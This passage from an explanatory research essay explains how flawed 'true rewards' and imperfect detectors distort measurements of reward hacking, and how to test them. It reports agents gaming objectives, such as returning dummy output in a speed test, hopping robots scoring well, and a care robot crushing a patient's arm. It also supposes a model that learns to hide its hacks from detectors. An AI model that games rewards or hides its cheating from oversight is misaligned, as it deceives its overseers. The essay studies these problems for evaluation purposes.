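The correction matters most when rates are low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made similar criticisms, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. The formula lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2.1% but hardly changes a raw rate of 20%. Detectors of reward hacking can have much lower specificity. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors, and they wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of clean responses. With the worst detector, a model that never hacked would have a measured hacking rate of about 35%.

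The correction is also most fragile at low rates. If the specificity in the invented example were 96% and the experimenter believed it was 95%, a true rate of 1% would come out as −0.3%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case in which the specificity for one catalogue of films was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The problem is worse when the judge flags nothing, because the correction then can't produce a positive rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the judge found no defects and people confirmed 23.

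Even a well-estimated correction only brings T into line with the calibration labels. If the labellers make the same mistakes as T, T's sensitivity and specificity look better than they are, and the shared error stays in the result. Labellers can come to share these mistakes by accident. In the study of recommenders, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have drawn the labellers towards it.

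### Which mitigation works better

T can be wrong about two mitigations and still compare them correctly, as long as its error is the same for both. The comparison can mislead when T omits something that only one of them affects. In an invented example from the traffic simulator, mitigation A penalises the policy for departing from ordinary human driving, and mitigation B forces the ramp car to merge within 30 seconds, even without a comfortable gap. T is still the mean commute, while G adds 2 seconds to it for each near-collision per 100 cars.

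| Training | Mean commute (s) | Near-collisions per 100 cars | Total cost under G (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On P, no mitigation | 129 | 0 | 129 |
| On P with A | 95 | 1 | 97 |
| On P with B | 88 | 6 | 100 |

B wins under T, and A wins under G. The ranking reverses once a near-collision is worth more than $7/5 = 1.4$ seconds. The claim that both mitigations help holds at higher values too. It fails for B only above about 6.8 seconds, and for A only above 34 seconds.

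If A and B caused the same number of near-collisions, leaving near-collisions out of T would not affect the comparison between them, however much near-collisions matter. An experimenter therefore needs to list only the omissions that the mitigations affect differently. Omissions probably tend to count against mitigations like A, because human drivers do many useful things that nobody has written into a reward, and a policy that stays close to their driving keeps some of these without getting credit.

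With yes-or-no verdicts, the ranking of two mitigations also stays correct if sensitivity and specificity are the same for both and add up to more than 1, because the observed rate then rises with the true one. But a mitigation may change how easy the remaining hacks are to spot. Suppose it leaves the hacking rate at 5% but teaches the model to hide its hacks, so that sensitivity drops from 0.8 to 0.3. The observed rate falls from 8.75% to 6.25%. An experimenter who corrects both figures with the old sensitivity gets 5% before and 1.7% after, and reports that the mitigation removed two thirds of the hacking.

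Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. He compared two models on biology questions with known answers, so he could check the judge's verdicts. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, at 33.0 points, with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did noticeably better on Qwen's.

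Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Another estimator, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, got the direction right but put the lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when a judge is this bad, which seems right.

Close comparisons can go wrong even with a better judge. The two models were within 0.3 points of each other on mathematics questions, yet Gemma was about 4 points behind in the raw verdicts of both judges, with intervals that excluded zero.

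### Sudden shifts

Where a phase transition appears on a graph of T, and whether it appears at all, can depend on T's weights. In the epidemic task, T is P with a political cost added. Suppose that five networks of increasing size have these invented scores:

| Network | P | Political cost | T, weight 1 | T, weight 0.5 | T, weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
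| 3 | 14 | 1 | 13 | 13.5 | 13.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| 5 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 15.5 |

At each step, T falls if the weight is greater than the gain in P divided by the increase in political cost. This ratio is $2/3$ for the fourth network and $1/3$ for the fifth. With a weight of 1, T starts to fall at the fourth network. With 0.5 it starts to fall at the fifth, and with 0.25 it never falls. With a weight of zero, T equals P, which rises throughout.

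The political cost column is the same in every version. The larger network in Pan and colleagues' experiment imposed restrictions early, and that remains true whatever weight a reader puts on unrest. It also remains true that the car stops merging, however a reader scores the outcome. The claim that behaviour changed abruptly is therefore safer than the claim that performance collapsed, and an experimenter can support it with a simple plot, such as the share of ramp cars that merge.

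T can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose all drivers on a given network wait equally long on the ramp, and the wait is 20, 35, 50 and 65 seconds for four successive networks. If T is the share of drivers who wait less than a minute, it stays at 100% for the first three networks and drops to zero at the fourth. A plot of the waiting time would have shown it rising steadily toward the one-minute threshold.

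### Detectors that learn what counts as bad from T

Polynomaly, Pan and colleagues' benchmark for detecting misaligned policies, takes its labels from one researcher's comparison of T scores. Pan and colleagues excluded the policies that the researcher found ambiguous, which left between 10 and 23 policies per task. A detector is given a trusted policy that performs acceptably and a second policy to evaluate. The baseline detectors measure how differently the two policies act in the same situations, and a bigger difference gives a higher suspicion score.

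Detectors are scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the policies labelled problematic are really acceptable, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled acceptable are really problematic. Let $A$ be the AUROC with correct labels. If we pick one policy from each group, there are three possibilities:

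1. Both labels are right, with probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$. The detector puts the pair in the labelled order with probability $A$.
2. Both labels are wrong, with probability $\alpha\beta$. The detector then puts the pair in the labelled order with probability $1-A$.
3. One label is wrong, so both policies are really of the same kind. If the errors are random, the order is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives a relation that Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*:

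$$\text{observed AUROC} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,A + \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have 0.78, and one with 0.80 appears to have 0.71. Both move towards 0.5 and the gap shrinks, but the better detector still scores higher.

The effect is larger when hacks are rare. If the true hacking rate is 5% and the labels come from the invented T in the hacking-rate example (sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.95), about 54% of the runs labeled as hacks are clean, and about 1% of those labeled as clean are hacks. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score about 0.70 against these labels, so its developer might well discard it.

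All this assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, which is doubtful when the errors come from a term in T. The 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies in the epidemic set make 42 pairs, and the best baseline detector put 37 of them in the right order, an AUROC of 88.1%. If the political cost doesn't belong in T and one of the six problematic policies is really acceptable, there are 40 pairs instead. The AUROC then drops to 75% (30 pairs in the right order) if that policy was the one the detector ranked most suspicious, but rises to 100% if it was the one involved in all five mistakes.

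The drop seems more likely here. The detector flags unusual behaviour, and the political cost penalises governments that act before others would. A policy that locks down early for good reasons could get both a high suspicion score and a bad label, so a false alarm would count as a correct detection.

Newer benchmarks are much larger but still have this problem. Quan and colleagues combined eleven public datasets, whose labels came from human review, language-model judges or fixed rules. The four strongest detectors that they ran on every dataset had AUROCs 7.7 to 12.2 percentage points lower on the two datasets of long tool-using runs than on the others. Label errors could produce a gap of that size. If $\alpha + \beta$ were 0.2 on those two datasets and zero elsewhere, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.96 would drop to about 0.87. There's no sign that the labels are that bad, and human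 reviewers checked many of them, so these runs are probably harder to judge. Quan and colleagues caution that length, task and verification method all change together.

HackBench, a benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), labels the particular commands with which an agent cheated, and its makers audited those labels. In one example, an agent returned dummy output during a speed test. A second reader can look at that command and agree or disagree with the label, which is much harder when a label records only that one policy's T score was low compared with the rest.

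### Which conclusions survive which errors

| Conclusion | Independent random error in T | Error that T shares with P | Term that T omits or weights wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on P lowers T | Survives with enough runs | Survives | Survives |
| Training on P does harm | Survives with enough runs | Survives if T fell | Can reverse |
| Size of the shortfall | Right on average, but noisier | Too small | Can be too small or too large |
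| Hacking rate | Biased, but correctable | Too low, and uncorrectable if the labellers share the error | Depends on which runs it affects |
| Order of two mitigations | Survives if both face the same error rates | Favours the one that exploits the shared error more | Can reverse if it affects them differently |
| Sudden shift in T | Harder to see | Can disappear | Can move, appear or disappear |
| AUROC of a detector | Moves towards one half, order survives | Too high if the detector makes the same error | Can move either way |

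The second row separates falls in T from rises because training on P tends to exploit any error that P and T share, which inflates T. If T falls despite this inflation, G has probably fallen further, but if T rises, the inflation may account for the whole improvement.

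## How to test a true reward before relying on it

Comparing P with T can't reveal an error that both share, so testing whether T is good enough requires evidence from outside the basic protocol. Some checks can be done by hand in an afternoon, while others need new training runs or human judges.

### Checks on paper

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight sanity checks for reward functions, most of which can be done without training an agent. They applied the checks to 19 papers on agents that learn to drive and studied ten of those papers in detail.

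One check is to score two runs that nearly everyone would rank the same way, such as a car staying parked and a car driving halfway to its destination and crashing. Knox and colleagues could work out both scores for nine of the reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher. This can easily happen when a reward function gives points for progress. Suppose a car gets 5 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 20 for a crash. Crashing halfway then scores $25 - 20 = 5$, and staying parked scores zero.

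Another check measures how much risk a reward accepts. It adds a third run, in which the car arrives safely, and finds the probability $p$ for which

$$U(\text{parked}) = p\,U(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,U(\text{crashes})$$

where $U$ is the total reward for a run. A car that arrives with probability $p$ is then exactly as good as one that never leaves. If we raise the invented crash penalty to 65 points, parking beats crashing, as it should. But $p$ is only $4/9$, which works out to one crash every 13 kilometres. A car that crashed every 14 kilometres would still score better than a parked one. To break even at one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be 500,000 points.

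The two published rewards that ranked the crash correctly did badly on this check. Even the strictest of the nine would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it. A designer might keep the penalty low on purpose, because an agent penalized too heavily for crashes early in training may learn never to move. That is a reason to lower the penalty in P, perhaps only at the start of training, but not in T.

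The other checks are for terms that reward a way of driving instead of its results, loopholes that trained agents exploit, missing or duplicated terms, signs that the designer tuned the reward by trial and error, and gaps in the task description. Thirteen of the 19 papers used terms that rewarded habits such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. In a true reward, such a term would penalise a driver for changing lanes to give a pedestrian more room.

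The check for gaps in the description applies to the ramp. "Mean commute time" is not a complete T until someone states when a run ends, because the verdict on parking can depend on when the simulation stops. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run.

These checks can reveal a flaw only if somebody thinks to make the right comparison. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses a program to search for driving situations that expose flaws in a reward, so that the designer can revise it. In one of these situations, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, which a designer looking for hard cases might well have skipped. However, the experiment simulated the designer with a fixed ground-truth reward, so it tested whether the search could help recover a reward that somebody had already written.

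### How experts go wrong

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning wrote rewards for a very small task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. T is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

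When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards had a best policy that did as well on T as possible, but only 14 did when the food and water were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues attribute most of these failures to people rating how good each state is without adding up what the agent would collect over a whole run. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that stays by the water collects 0.3 on most steps, whereas one that goes to eat risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

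Booth and colleagues see this as support for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' idea that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants. It is also a reason to work out the best policy under a true reward in several layouts, including awkward ones, whenever the environment is small enough.

The participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. An experimenter can do the same to T by adjusting it until the results look right, which tends to favour the method she was testing at the time. Knox and colleagues accept changes to a reward after watching an agent if the behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what the task should measure. That seems a good rule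 for T, provided the experimenter reports the change and rescores every method.

Booth and colleagues could count these mistakes only because their task has an agreed T. They acknowledge that specifying T is often hard in itself.

### Training on T and watching the agent

The most direct way to find out whether an agent can game T is to train one on T, at least as hard as the experimenter would train one on P, and watch what it does.

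Laidlaw and colleagues ran the training half of this check in four environments to get an upper limit on the T score. The gridworld in the table is a version of the tomato-watering world, and all scores are medians over five runs.

| Environment | Trained on T | Best result from training on P with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −930 | −1,150 |
| Epidemic | −2.65 | −10.24 |
| Glucose | −43,400 | −47,600 |
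| Gridworld | 8.54 | 9.17 |

In the gridworld, penalised agents scored higher on T than the agent trained on T. The penalty probably helped by keeping them close to a base policy that Laidlaw and colleagues had made by training on T and adding 10% random moves. They also reported whichever penalty strength scored best on T. Still, the agent trained on T missed a better policy, so it could also miss a loophole. If it behaves well, the experimenter has learned only that this algorithm, with this much training, didn't find a way to cheat.

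The choice of algorithm and settings can greatly affect the results. In Booth and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on one reward collected about seven times as much T over their training with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99. It is therefore worth training on T with more than one algorithm before deciding whether T is safe or faulty.

The scores in the table can't show whether an agent cheated, because T produced them. The epidemic agent deserves the closest look, because its large lead could come from skill or from a flaw in T or the simulator. Someone would have to go through its decisions day by day to tell which.

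An experimenter can also write the cheating policy by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) did this for HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. The study compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent on it and revises it. People rated 67 clips of the robot. Nine of the clips scored at least 75% on HumanoidBench's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training as the cause, the researchers scripted two policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned comparable scores. A script like this proves that a loophole exists without needing an optimiser to find it, but the person writing it has to suspect the loophole first.

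### A second standard and a blind sample

Scoring a policy on the true reward can't reveal what that reward omits, but scoring it on a standard that measures something else may. Assistax, a simulator of robots that care for people, includes a task in which the robot scratches a patient's itch. One policy in the reward-design study scored well on the task's ordinary reward but badly on a second reward meant to reflect human preferences. At one point, the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

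The second standard should come from different people or measurements, since a copy of T would repeat T's mistakes. It can also be people's rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward's ranking of sets of runs matches a stakeholder's. It warns that the score may mislead if the stakeholder's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

In a blind sample, people judge recorded runs without knowing which method produced them or how T scored them. The sample has to include runs on which P and T agree, because errors they share appear only in those runs. It also has to be reasonably large. If a fraction $q$ of the runs that both score as successes are bad, the chance of finding no bad runs among $n$ of them is $(1-q)^n$. A reviewer who checks 100 and finds none bad can be 95% confident only that $q$ is below about 3%.

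In the reward-design study, two of the researchers rated 257 clips from 22 tasks without knowing where each clip came from. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so in the way they expected. The clips for each task covered a range of benchmark scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the raters and the benchmark put the clips in the same order. Both averages run from 0 to 1.

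| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple robots) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. On HumanoidBench, people gave low ratings to robots that the benchmark rewarded, such as one that hopped backwards, and the people were probably right. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark did because the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient. The benchmark measures contact directly, so it is more likely to be right there. An experimenter can use disagreements to decide which behavior to inspect, but she still has to find out whether the ratings or the benchmark is wrong.

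The raters agreed fairly well about completion (a correlation of 0.83 across 24 clips) and less well about naturalness (0.54 across 17 clips), though few clips had scores from both raters. The raters were also researchers on the project, so they knew the tasks better than most people. They thought the robot had largely or fully completed the task in 75 clips, but 11 of those got low marks for naturalness. A completion score would not detect this kind of failure, which appeared even in a small sample.

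A model used as the judge may fail on high-scoring clips, which the experimenter most needs to check because a shared error would go unnoticed there. On these clips, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

### Changing T's terms and weights

Much of the doubt about a T concerns its weights, which an experimenter can change without training a new agent. Suppose T is a weighted sum of several costs, with a lowest and a highest reasonable weight for each. The difference between two policies' scores is then

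$$\Delta T = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on the $i$th cost and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two policies on it. A sum like this takes its smallest value when every weight is at one end of its range. With three weights there are eight such combinations, and if one policy wins in all eight, it wins for every set of weights in between.

In the invented comparison of two traffic mitigations, suppose reasonable people would accept anywhere from 0 to 5 seconds of extra average commute to avoid one near-collision per 100 cars. Both mitigations help at every value in that range, but which one helps more depends on the value chosen, so the experimenter shouldn't say which is better.

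The experimenter could base the range on what the law permits and forbids, following the approach of Knox and colleagues' risk check. The United States lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, so they take the crash rates of sober and drunk teenagers as rough bounds on the risk that society accepts. For other trade-offs, the experimenter could ask the people affected. If some of them reject a term, as some would reject the political cost in the epidemic reward, the range should include zero.

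The experimenter can add terms in the same way. Knox and colleagues' list for driving includes fuel, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law, passengers' comfort and effects on people outside the car. Mean commute time measures none of these. Adding a term to T is easy if the simulator records the relevant quantity. If it doesn't, or if nobody thinks of the term, reweighting the existing terms gives a false sense of robustness.

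These tests work because the agents trained on P and the experimenter uses T only to score them. If an agent trained on T, or if she used T to choose the strength of a penalty, she has to repeat the training or the choice for each version of T.

### Checking the automatic checkers

Researchers with thousands of runs to score often write programs to flag reward hacking, and then someone has to check the programs. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and compared them with three experts' labels on 2,156 runs. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.847, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The detectors had a precision of 78.4%, so about 22 of every 100 runs they flagged were clean, and a recall of 81.7%, so they missed about 18 of every 100 hacks.

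Another 13,091 runs had no expert labels. Shihab and colleagues counted one of these as a hack if at least three detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and report accuracy only for the runs that experts labelled. One of the detectors compares a run's proxy reward with its score on the true objective, so it cannot detect a hack that raises both.

Checkers written by a language model need at least as much scrutiny. In one project, OpenAI's o3 wrote office and fieldwork scenarios, some with a way to cheat and some without, along with short programs to decide whether a model's answer was a hack. The scenarios had already passed automatic quality filters when two human contractors reviewed 50 of them:

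- All 25 scenarios that were supposed to allow cheating did allow it. Of the 25 that were supposed to rule it out, 3 clearly allowed it and 5 were ambiguous.
- In 7 of the 50, at least one program had a major fault, meaning that it would misjudge ordinary answers. Another 30 had only minor faults, which affect unusual answers.
- Overall, 38 of the 50 were reliable, with the right kind of scenario and no major fault in the programs.

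The automatic filters had let through 12 unreliable scenarios out of 50, or 24%. The contractors each checked different scenarios, so how often they would have agreed is unknown. The sample was also small, but it was enough to show that scenarios without a way to cheat were less often reliable (16 of 25) than scenarios with one (22 of 25).

### A record of the choices behind T

Other people can repeat these checks only if they know what T is and why the designer chose it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes recording this kind of information in a Reward Report, which states what feedback the system uses, which performance measures the designers considered, and why they thought the states, actions and rewards were appropriate. It also sets out when the designers will revise the report based on how the system performs. Gilbert and colleagues want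 regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups to be able to use these reports to audit and contest design choices.

They had deployed systems in mind, but most of this also applies to a testbed. A report on the ramp experiment's T would give the formula, the length of a run and how T counts a car that never arrives. It would explain why the designers chose the mean over the median and whose delay they meant to measure, and list what they left out, such as near-collisions. It could also name a trigger for revision, such as an agent that raises T by keeping cars off the road.

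The report should also include disagreements. Shihab and colleagues chose their true objectives more carefully than most. Five experts independently proposed objectives for each environment, then rated them over three rounds, and an objective needed at least 80% support to be included. The experts also played the parts of users, developers and businesses to look for conflicts. But an expert playing a user may not object to what a real user would. The 80% threshold also removes contested objectives from T, and readers may need to know about those.

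A Reward Report doesn't itself improve T, since it can accurately record a bad choice. But Knox and colleagues suggest that writing out the full specification may lead designers to notice problems themselves.

### Whether each check is one more proxy

Each of these checks relies on another proxy. Human raters miss what the camera doesn't show, a second reward has its own omissions, and somebody has to decide which weights are reasonable. An imperfect check can still be informative, but a wrong T must be likely to fail it, preferably for different reasons than it fails the other checks.

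Suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 30% chance that T has a fault serious enough to overturn her conclusion. She runs three checks, each of which would catch such a fault half the time and never raises a false alarm, and T passes all three. If the checks miss faults independently, all three miss a given fault one time in eight, and the chance that T is faulty falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.125}{0.3 \times 0.125 + 0.7} \approx 5\%$$

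If all three checks miss the same faults, the second and third add no information, and the chance of a serious fault is still about 18%. Suppose instead that the checks are independent, but no available check can detect a fifth of serious faults. The chance after three passes is then about 11%, and further passes cannot bring it below about 8%.

In the reward-design study, the human raters and the model judge both worked from images, so their checks partly overlap. Neither could have measured the force on the patient's arm. A reward based on force can detect that, but it would not help spot a robot that walks strangely. Using a force-based reward together with image-based ratings is therefore more useful than having two panels of raters watch the same clips.

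The amount of checking needed depends on the experiment's purpose. An experimenter who only wants to show that training on mean velocity lengthens commutes can skip most of these checks. If she wants to recommend one mitigation over another, she should vary the weights and have people judge a sample of runs from both without knowing which mitigation produced each run. Someone who intends to train on T needs to train on it in simulation first to see what a strong optimiser does with it. For an insulin controller trained on a glucose score, even passing all of these checks would only justify starting a carefully supervised trial with patients.
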